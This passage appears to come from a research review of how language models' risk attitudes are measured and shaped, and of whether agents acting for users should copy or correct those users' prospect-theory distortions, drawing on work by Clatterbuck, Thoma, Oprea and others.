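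On a questionnaire about everyday risks, DPO with different targets produced large differences in financial risk taking but smaller ones in health, ethics, recreation and social life. When the models chose among four lotteries instead of two, their choices still followed their targets, though less closely.

These results show that training a language model on preferences about gambles can give it a risk attitude, but not that this happens by accident when raters judge ordinary answers.

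### Four studies that disagree

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with 400 invented personas. When asked directly about the personas' risk attitudes, the models gave answers that differed clearly between personas. Llama, for example, called 44% of the men and 4% of the women risk loving. But when the models played each persona and compared a gamble with a list of sure amounts, the personas made almost no difference. Llama's average λ was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women.

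With Llama's average parameters, a gain of $100 counts about three times as much as a loss of $100, the opposite of human loss aversion. Liu, Yang and Tam conclude that both models are strongly risk-seeking, but OLMo's exponents were within 1% of 1 and its λ was about 1.03, which is close to risk neutrality. The prompt stated the expected value of every gamble, so a model could answer by comparing two numbers.

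They then used DPO to teach the models which statements about risk, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles," suit which persona. Before this training, Llama had a λ of 0.42 when playing risk-seeking personas and 0.32 when playing cautious ones, the reverse of the expected order. Afterwards, the values were 0.16 and 0.55, which is the right order, but even the cautious personas were far below the human average of about 2. The training labels came from a model's own guesses about each persona, so the method can reinforce stereotypes such as the one about women.

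Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found equally erratic loss aversion in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an established economic experiment and sampled each answer 256 times. The estimates of λ ran from 0.01 to 4.00, compared with 2.63 for people in a 2010 study in Vietnam. Prospect theory fitted two of the models too badly for their parameters to mean much, though it tended to fit larger models better.

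Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the percentages in the lotteries with words. To estimate the percentage equivalent to "unlikely" for each model, they offered it a choice between an unlikely prize and a *p*% chance of the same prize, and looked for the *p* at which it chose each option half the time. If the model chose the percentage option in 96 of 256 answers at 20% and in 160 at 30%, they would match "unlikely" to 25%. They did this for 14 expressions and rewrote the lotteries with the closest matches. General risk aversion stayed fairly stable for most models, but λ and the probability weighting changed substantially, and some of Mistral-7B's estimates reached the limit of the permitted range. The matches were only approximate, which may explain part of the change. People might also choose differently when probabilities are given in words, but the study had no human comparison group.

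Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct without first assuming a formula. They asked it to choose between two gambles with prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars, then paired the gamble it chose with a new random one. Over 3,000 such choices, the gambles Gemma favoured turned up most often. The resulting map looked like neither expected utility, under which lines of equally good gambles are straight and parallel, nor CPT, under which they curve. The researchers compared the map by eye with only one set of CPT parameters, so another set might fit better. A curve can predict most of a model's choices, as Wang, Li and Chen's did for instruction-tuned Llama, without matching the shape of its preferences.

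Zhu and colleagues also found a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that predicted these preferences. Strengthening the pattern made the model choose riskier gambles, and reversing it made the model more cautious. These adjustments also changed how Gemma rated 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses. An attitude a model learns in one area may therefore affect its behaviour in others.

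The closest match to people comes from a foraging game in Okada, Garg and colleagues' *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026). A player chooses one of nine places to look for food. Place *x* yields *x*² points, but the chance of an attack, in which the player loses 10 points, rises with *x* and has to be learned from experience. The researchers fitted an exponent θ, where values below 1 mean risk aversion. Llama-3.3-70B without a persona averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and 764 people averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.33. With a persona, the model averaged 0.33, 0.70 or 1.40, depending on the persona.

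Okada and colleagues describe the smaller spread as a compression of human variety. But the model's results come from 100 runs of one model with one prompt, and repeated runs should differ less than different people do. The exponent also curves gains and losses in the same way, so the similarity to people does not show whether the model is loss averse.

### Frontier models in 2026

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) with 100 people. The tasks were to fly a drone in unpredictable wind, decide how urgently a patient needs care and divide money between investments. The models and people rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how to act, and the researchers sorted the actions into five levels from most cautious to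 most aggressive. Having both the rating and the action makes it possible to distinguish a model that underestimates danger from one that rates it accurately but still takes the risk.

Five of the models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. All six fell in a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive.

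Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages people's attitudes. The reward-model calculation above shows one way this could happen, but six models would be unlikely to span as wide a range as 100 people even without averaging. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the attitudes come from the text, the architecture or the feedback.

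In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by the average and standard deviation of their returns. All twelve were risk averse, but to different degrees, so a client's portfolio could depend on which company's model gave the advice.

Their method measures the preference directly in open models, using the score, called a logit, that a model computes for each possible token before it answers "A" or "B". If the logit for A is 2 higher than the logit for B, the model picks A over B with odds of *e*² ≈ 7.4 to 1 at the standard sampling setting. The models ranked investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. But changing an option's position in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred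 one of the other two. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched them closely.

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) had earlier compared 30 models and found attitudes ranging from risk averse to risk seeking, so the uniform caution of these twelve models may depend on which models were tested or on the task.

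### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement about language models' risk attitudes comes from how much the models are allowed to calculate. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles and found that the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost exactly as an agent that maximises expected value would. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were less consistent, and their answers depended on the order of the options and on whether the question was about gains or losses. Neither group chose much like people did. The highest correlation between a leading model's choices and people's was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

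Most of the studies that reported risk preferences far from neutral prevented the models from calculating. Wang, Lin and colleagues turned off reasoning in the open models and told the others not to compute expected values. Buchanan and Foster limited each answer to a single token. These studies show how models choose without calculating, but an assistant that advises on investments will usually be able to calculate.

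Risk preferences also depend on how the odds are presented. Ge and colleagues sometimes stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of 100 dollars, and sometimes showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead. With the lists, people moved closer to maximising expected value, and their fitted overweighting of rare events almost disappeared. Conversational models moved further from maximising expected value, and three of the four leading ones overweighted rare events more than they did with stated odds. Neither format fully matches Okada and colleagues' game, where the agent's own choices determine what it learns.

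The choice of formula can change the estimates as much as the choice of model. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies every value, so a person who is very loss averse looks the same as one who chooses very consistently. Ge and colleagues therefore fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human answers. Both fitted about equally well, but their estimates were very different. One gave a value-curve exponent of 0.04 and a weighting parameter of 0.13, which would mean extreme risk aversion and extreme probability distortion. The other gave 0.87 and 0.79, close to the classic estimates.

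Memory of famous experiments is harder to rule out. A model that recognises one of Kahneman and Tversky's questions can give the well-known human answer, or the textbook rational one, without having the preference that answer implies. Ge and colleagues changed the amounts and odds to make this less likely, but a model may still recognise the type of question.

Another difference from people is that a language model can't be paid or made to bear a loss, so every gamble is hypothetical, and its answer may reflect what it would advise or what a character in the prompt would do. Hypothetical gambles are also a weakness of some experiments with people, including Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, which paid students a flat fee.

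### Telling inheritance from imitation

A model inherits a risk attitude if training on people's text or judgements changes its default behaviour, including in situations unlike those in its training. It only imitates one if it acts out a description it recognises.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) contains a clear case of models imitating a risk attitude. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku bid 8.40 too much on average when told to be risk seeking, and models bid 4.71 too little when told to be risk averse. The models were responding to the label, since a real attitude to risk would not have changed their bids.

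To test whether models inherit loss aversion through feedback, researchers would first recruit two groups of raters whose loss aversion they had already measured. Lowering the loss-aversion coefficient λ from 2.25 to 1 reduces the gain that makes up for an even chance of losing 100 dollars from 274 dollars to about 109. Each group would rate ordinary answers that involve no gambles, such as travel plans and career advice. Developers would train copies of the same model on each group's ratings, repeating the training several times because runs vary. They would then test all the copies and the original on unfamiliar gambles with a neutral prompt. If the copies trained by the more loss-averse raters required larger gains to accept a gamble, they would have inherited the raters' attitude.

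Existing studies cover parts of this test. Wang, Li and Chen used target curves that work like artificial raters with a known attitude to risk, but applied them only to gambles. Liu, Yang and Tam found a form of transfer, since training on statements changed how the models valued gambles, but those statements were explicitly about attitudes to risk.

Ge and colleagues come closest to comparing a model before and after feedback, because the developers of the open model Olmo-3 published versions from successive stages of training. When the odds were stated, the value-curve exponent of the 7-billion-parameter conversational model was 0.88 after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. The probability-weighting parameter stayed at 0.80 to 0.81. The reasoning version changed only from 1.27 to 1.33. When the models were given lists of past payoffs instead, the estimates moved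 more, but in no consistent direction.

Ge and colleagues suggest that the SFT stage is the main source of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. SFT could also explain the shift towards caution in Wang, Li and Chen's instruction-tuned Llama, since it is part of instruction tuning. But the Olmo-3 comparison uses only three basic pairs of gambles and starts after SFT, so it doesn't show how SFT changed the base model. Nobody measured the risk attitudes behind the preference data. If those preferences were neutral about risk on average, feedback would have passed on no bias towards or against risk.

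## Choosing for someone else: copy the person's risk attitude or correct it

Wang, Li and Chen showed that fine-tuning can give a language model a chosen attitude to risk. A designer whose agent makes decisions for another person has to choose whether the agent should copy that person's attitude, including the distortions that prospect theory describes, or correct some of those distortions.

### Three agents for one user

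Suppose an agent asks a user with the 1992 parameters which sure amount is exactly as good as a 50% chance of winning 1,000 dollars. CPT gives an even chance a weight of 0.421, so the user answers

$$1{,}000\times 0.421^{1/0.88}\approx 374$$

From then on, the agent chooses between gambles and sure amounts on the user's behalf. It could interpret the answer in three ways:

- The copier applies CPT with the user's parameters, so it chooses as the user would.
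- The inferrer assumes that the user treats probabilities correctly and is cautious only because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. It looks for the exponent α at which 374^α is half of 1,000^α, and finds about 0.70.
- The corrector attributes part of the caution to probability weighting. It replaces the decision weights with the true probabilities and keeps the value curve, with its exponent of 0.88.

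The table shows the smallest sure amount, in dollars, that each agent would accept instead of the gamble.

| Gamble | Average | Copier | Inferrer | Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 1,000 | 500 | 374 | 374 | 455 |
| 90% chance of 1,000 | 900 | 679 | 861 | 887 |
| 1% chance of 1,000 | 10 | 37 | 1.4 | 5 |

The copier raises the decision weight to the power 1/0.88. The weight is 0.712 for a 90% chance and 0.055 for a 1% chance. The corrector raises the true probability to the same power, and the inferrer raises it to the power 1/0.70.

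Given a choice between a sure 700 dollars and the 90% gamble, an agent that copies the user's risk attitude takes the sure money. An agent that corrects it gambles, and the user gets nothing one time in ten. Given a choice between a sure 20 dollars and the 1% chance, the copying agent gambles and the correcting agent takes the 20 dollars.

The inferrer matches the user's only answer exactly but misjudges the other gambles. It values the 90% chance much more highly than the user does, and the 1% chance at less than a twentieth of the user's value. A more curved utility makes a large prize less attractive at every probability, so it cannot reproduce the user's liking for long shots. Asking the user to value the 90% chance would show whether the inferrer is wrong. If the answer is about 679 dollars, probability weighting explains the user's caution. If it is about 861 dollars, the inferrer was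 right, and the corrector would be removing a distortion that the user never had.

A model that copies the user's risk attitude is the right one for predicting what the user will do, even if that attitude is unwise. Kwon and colleagues' robot arm had to predict which tower a person would build, and the wisdom of the choice didn't matter. Whether to copy or correct the attitude matters once the agent acts for the user.

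### Reasons to copy

The user may care about the risk itself. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), an OpenAI-funded report, imagines a financial adviser who makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings. The bet pays off, and the client ends up slightly richer than a safe investment would have made them. The client has lost nothing if their risk attitude is only a strategy for getting money, but if they dislike the risk itself, the adviser has deprived them of something they value. On that second view, an agent should copy the user's risk attitude.

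The philosopher Lara Buchak defends caution even for people who care only about results. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Buchak argues that two people can want the same things equally and agree on the odds, yet differ in how they pursue those things. One of them may reasonably think that being sure of something moderately good serves their aims better than having a chance at something very good.

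This argument supports the copier's caution about the 50% and 90% chances, where the user gives extra weight to ending up with nothing. It is harder to apply to the 1% chance, where the user gives extra weight to the best outcome. A designer who accepts Buchak's argument might therefore build a partial copier, which keeps the user's caution about likely gains but values the 1% chance at 5 dollars.

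Users also have to accept what an agent does. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect cautious users to distrust an agent that takes large risks, and bold users to find a timid one frustrating. They distinguish off-the-shelf tools from proxy agents, which represent their users, for example by sending emails and arranging meetings in their name. A proxy agent should therefore act as its user would. A tool, such as an investment fund, only has to produce good results, so experts can set its attitude to risk and users can choose among several.

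An agent that copies a person's risk attitude with a formula can still choose differently from that person. In Maurice Allais's famous question, most people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. A copier with the 1992 parameters values the gamble about one and a half times as highly as the certain million, so it chooses the gamble, as does the corrector. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against treating any theory of risk as the truth about a particular user, because different theories fit different people, and probably the same person at different times.

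### The same gamble in two wordings

A copier also reproduces inconsistencies that few users would defend. Suppose the user receives 1,000 dollars and then faces a 50% chance of losing all of it. The user still ends up with 1,000 dollars or nothing with equal probability, as in the earlier gamble on winning 1,000 dollars. But the copier now measures from 1,000 dollars and values the gamble the same as a sure loss of about 408, which would leave 592. It valued the earlier gamble at 374, so whoever words the offer can change its valuation by 218 dollars. The corrector arrives at 455 both times, provided that it always measures money from the same starting point.

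The user's attitude may also change over time. An agent that copies a casino gambler's attitude would have to choose between the plan the gambler made at the door and the wish to keep playing after a loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues see a similar conflict in saving for retirement, where caution in each investment can prevent the secure old age the person wants. They reproduce hypothetical figures from the broker Charles Schwab for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio grew to $389,519 and an aggressive one to $892,028, but their largest losses were 14.0% and 44.4% respectively. An agent that copies every short-term choice may therefore fail the person's long-term aim.

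### The same pattern without any risk

If the distortions are mistakes, there is less reason to copy them. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes with money in them. In one task, 90 boxes contained $25 each and 10 were empty. The lottery version paid participants the contents of one random box, while the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, paid them the average of all the boxes, $22.50. A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values it at more or less than its average is making a mistake that costs money.

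The 184 participants in the main experiment nevertheless showed the same four attitudes to mirrors as Tversky and Kahneman's students had shown to lotteries. This fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. Participants who deviated more in mirrors also deviated more in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

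Oprea concludes that people make much of this error because the value of a lottery is hard to work out, and that welfare analysis should not accommodate it. If so, an agent that can do the arithmetic has no reason to sell a 90% chance of 1,000 dollars for 679. Even the corrector might correct too little, because its exponent of 0.88 comes from the same kind of answers. Without that exponent, the three gambles are worth 500, 900 and 10 dollars.

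Choices in mirrors resembled choices in lotteries less when participants had more reason to concentrate. Among 113 students who received more training and five times the incentives, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

Critics who re-analysed the data in 2025 blamed confusion, since three quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake in the training questions. After they removed those people, the median participant valued mirrors at or near their true worth but still showed the prospect theory pattern in lotteries. Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the remaining participants' average valuations still show the pattern in mirrors, and that the correlation with lotteries remains. The questions were meant to train people, and their error rate fell sharply during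 the training.

*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) accepts that riskless choices can show the pattern but rejects the common reading that this refutes prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility must have unacceptable consequences, so they never presented the pattern as rational. They also based the theory on general features of perception, which apply to brightness and temperature as well as gambles. On this account, complexity helps to explain probability weighting and loss aversion rather than replacing them. Wakker expects careful experiments to find the pattern in mirrors, but notes that a first attempt did not.

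Wakker and Oprea therefore agree that an agent should not treat the pattern as a guide to what is good for its user. The critics' result is the better argument for copying, because a person who prices a mirror correctly but is still cautious about the matching lottery is not simply failing at arithmetic. An agent could test this by offering its user the average of 50 boxes with 1,000 dollars each and 50 empty ones. There is a good case for copying the user's caution if they value this offer at 500 dollars but an even chance of 1,000 dollars at only 374, and for correcting it if they value both at 374.

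### Removing the weighting from someone's answers

To correct a person's risk attitude, an agent has to infer the person's utility from their distorted answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, propose using prospect theory to interpret people's answers and expected utility to choose for them. They started from the observation that different ways of asking about the same utility gave systematically different results.

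The user in the example would show this discrepancy. Let the utility of nothing be 0 and that of 1,000 dollars be 1. The agent's first question fixed the gamble and asked for an equally good sure amount. Under expected utility, the user's answer implies that 374 dollars has a utility of 0.50. If the agent instead fixed the sure amount at 374 dollars and asked what chance of winning 1,000 dollars would be just as good, the user would say about 70%, which implies a utility of 0.70.

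The answers differ because the user now measures from the sure 374 dollars, so ending up with nothing feels like a loss. If *u* is the utility of 374 dollars, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − *u* with probability *p* and a loss of *u* otherwise. The user is indifferent when

$$w^+(p)\,(1-u)=\lambda\,w^-(1-p)\,u$$

which gives

$$u=\frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p)+\lambda\,w^-(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.70, the two weights are 0.534 and 0.328, so *u* = 0.534/(0.534 + 2.25 × 0.328) ≈ 0.42. When the agent asked for a sure amount, the user saw only gains, so the corrected utility is *w*⁺(0.5), which is also 0.42. A value curve with an exponent of 0.88 passes through that point.

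The two answers have to agree here because the imaginary user follows the formula exactly. Bleichrodt and colleagues found in their experiment that the correction also removed the discrepancy between real people's answers, and they recommend it when the biases can't be corrected in an interactive session with the person. An agent that talks to its user regularly could hold such sessions, showing the user the two conflicting answers and letting them resolve the conflict.

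A simpler approach is to avoid questions in which one option is certain. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (2005), Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues had 65 economics students in Murcia value states of ill health in five ways. Prospect theory gave more consistent values than expected utility when one option was certain, but not when both were gambles, because expected utility was already consistent there. However, the researchers suggest that this may be because the students overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do.

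Asking the user in the example to compare two gambles would give a badly wrong utility. This user finds a 35% chance of 374 dollars as good as a 6% chance of 1,000, so expected utility would assign 374 dollars a utility of 0.06/0.35 ≈ 0.17, far from 0.42. The correction also depends on accurate parameters. If an agent applies the 1992 medians to a user who distorts probabilities less than those students did, it will remove the user's real caution.

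### One gamble or ten thousand

A designer decides how an agent will act in thousands of similar choices for many users. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" to name the question of whom an artificial agent acts for. It could act for the individual user, or for a developer or regulator who controls many agents at once.

Thoma describes an automated centre that can send a rescue team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A risk-neutral centre chooses the gamble because it saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue and considers this neither irrational nor immoral. Over 100 independent cases, however, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling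 saves 150 on average and has about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100.

The smaller the gamble's average advantage, the more cases it takes for the gamble to reliably save more people than the certain rescue. In another version, the team has only a 34% chance of saving three people, so the gamble saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 cases, it does worse than the certain rescue of one person nearly half the time. It would take about 27,000 cases to reduce the chance of doing worse to 1%.

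Thoma concludes that an agent acting for an individual may need to be risk averse, while one acting for a developer or regulator should be risk neutral. The designer has to decide whom the agent is choosing for before deciding how it should handle risk.

Suppose 10,000 cautious users each have an independent 90% chance of 1,000 dollars, and a buyer offers each of them 700 dollars for that chance. An agent that copies their caution accepts, and the users receive 7 million dollars in total. An agent that corrects it refuses, and they almost certainly receive between 8.9 and 9.1 million. But about 1,000 of them receive nothing and would have preferred the 700 dollars. Although the developer can be nearly sure of the total, each user still faces the same odds. If the users pooled their winnings, each would get about 900 dollars, which the first agent would also choose over 700. Without pooling,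 a larger total gives a cautious user no reason to keep the gamble.

The argument is stronger when one user faces many gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would refuse a coin toss that wins 1,000 dollars or loses 750, but would accept 100 of them. The 100 tosses win 12,500 dollars on average and have about a 7% chance of an overall loss. If an agent makes far more decisions than its user used to make, copying the user's caution in each one may no longer serve the user well.

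These calculations assume that the gambles are independent. If 10,000 agents hold the same share, they win or lose together, and the total is as uncertain as a single user's result.

### When other people bear the loss

In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The car's own passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, but many drivers might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill about 300 people. Changing lanes would kill about 200, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

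The passenger's attitude to risk should count for less here than in a choice about the passenger's own money. People who do not know whether they will be at the roadside or in the other car are safer on average if cars change lanes.

Thoma nevertheless sees a drawback in imposing risk neutrality. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and neither the state nor technology companies controlled these decisions when humans made them. Owners would also have to live with the consequences of choices they would not have made. But copying each owner's caution instead would almost certainly lead to more deaths.

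Copying a user's caution can even make an agent reckless towards others. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a car whose passenger is very anxious about being late, so it drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to have the best chance of arriving on time. They therefore argue that developers should limit the risk attitudes an agent can adopt, whatever its user prefers.

### Who sets the attitude and who is responsible

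Developers may already be setting risk attitudes without intending to, as the differences between the models that Buchanan and Foster tested suggest.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a range of options, from agents that fully copy their users' risk attitudes to agents that all have the same attitude, fixed by the developer. In between, the developer can offer a menu of agents, or a default that adjusts partly to each user.

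When the user's attitude is unknown, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude. In Buchak's example, a driver who discovers that the back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to get the belts repaired and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that an overly cautious adviser deprives a client of chances to gain, and that the client can fairly complain about this. A developer who assumes that losses matter more than missed gains is already taking a strongly risk-averse position.

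They are also sceptical of questions like the one that produced the answer of 374 dollars, because the answers depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the questions. General statements about how much risk someone likes to take are less precise but more reliable. They suggest first sorting users into broad categories, which a learning system could then refine.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also propose that developers publish track records. For travel assistants with different risk attitudes, these could include the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. After a bad result, the agent could tell the user how likely that result had been and ask whether to keep making such decisions.

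Clatterbuck and colleagues hold that users and developers usually share responsibility for what an agent does, because it acts under their joint direction. They warn developers against setting things up so that the user takes the blame. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car alerted its supervising driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that the driver had enough support to be morally responsible. By the same reasoning, a user who has only a moment to approve an agent's risky plan has not really endorsed it.

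Thoma finds shared responsibility harder to defend. If designers make cars risk neutral to save the most lives overall, it seems unfair to blame an individual owner, because the decision makes sense only across thousands of cars. It also seems unfair to blame designers for the total number of deaths if more people die because the cars copy their owners' caution. A developer who overrides users' risk attitudes to improve the total outcome therefore has a strong reason to accept liability for individual losses, and could use part of the overall gain to compensate the people who lose.
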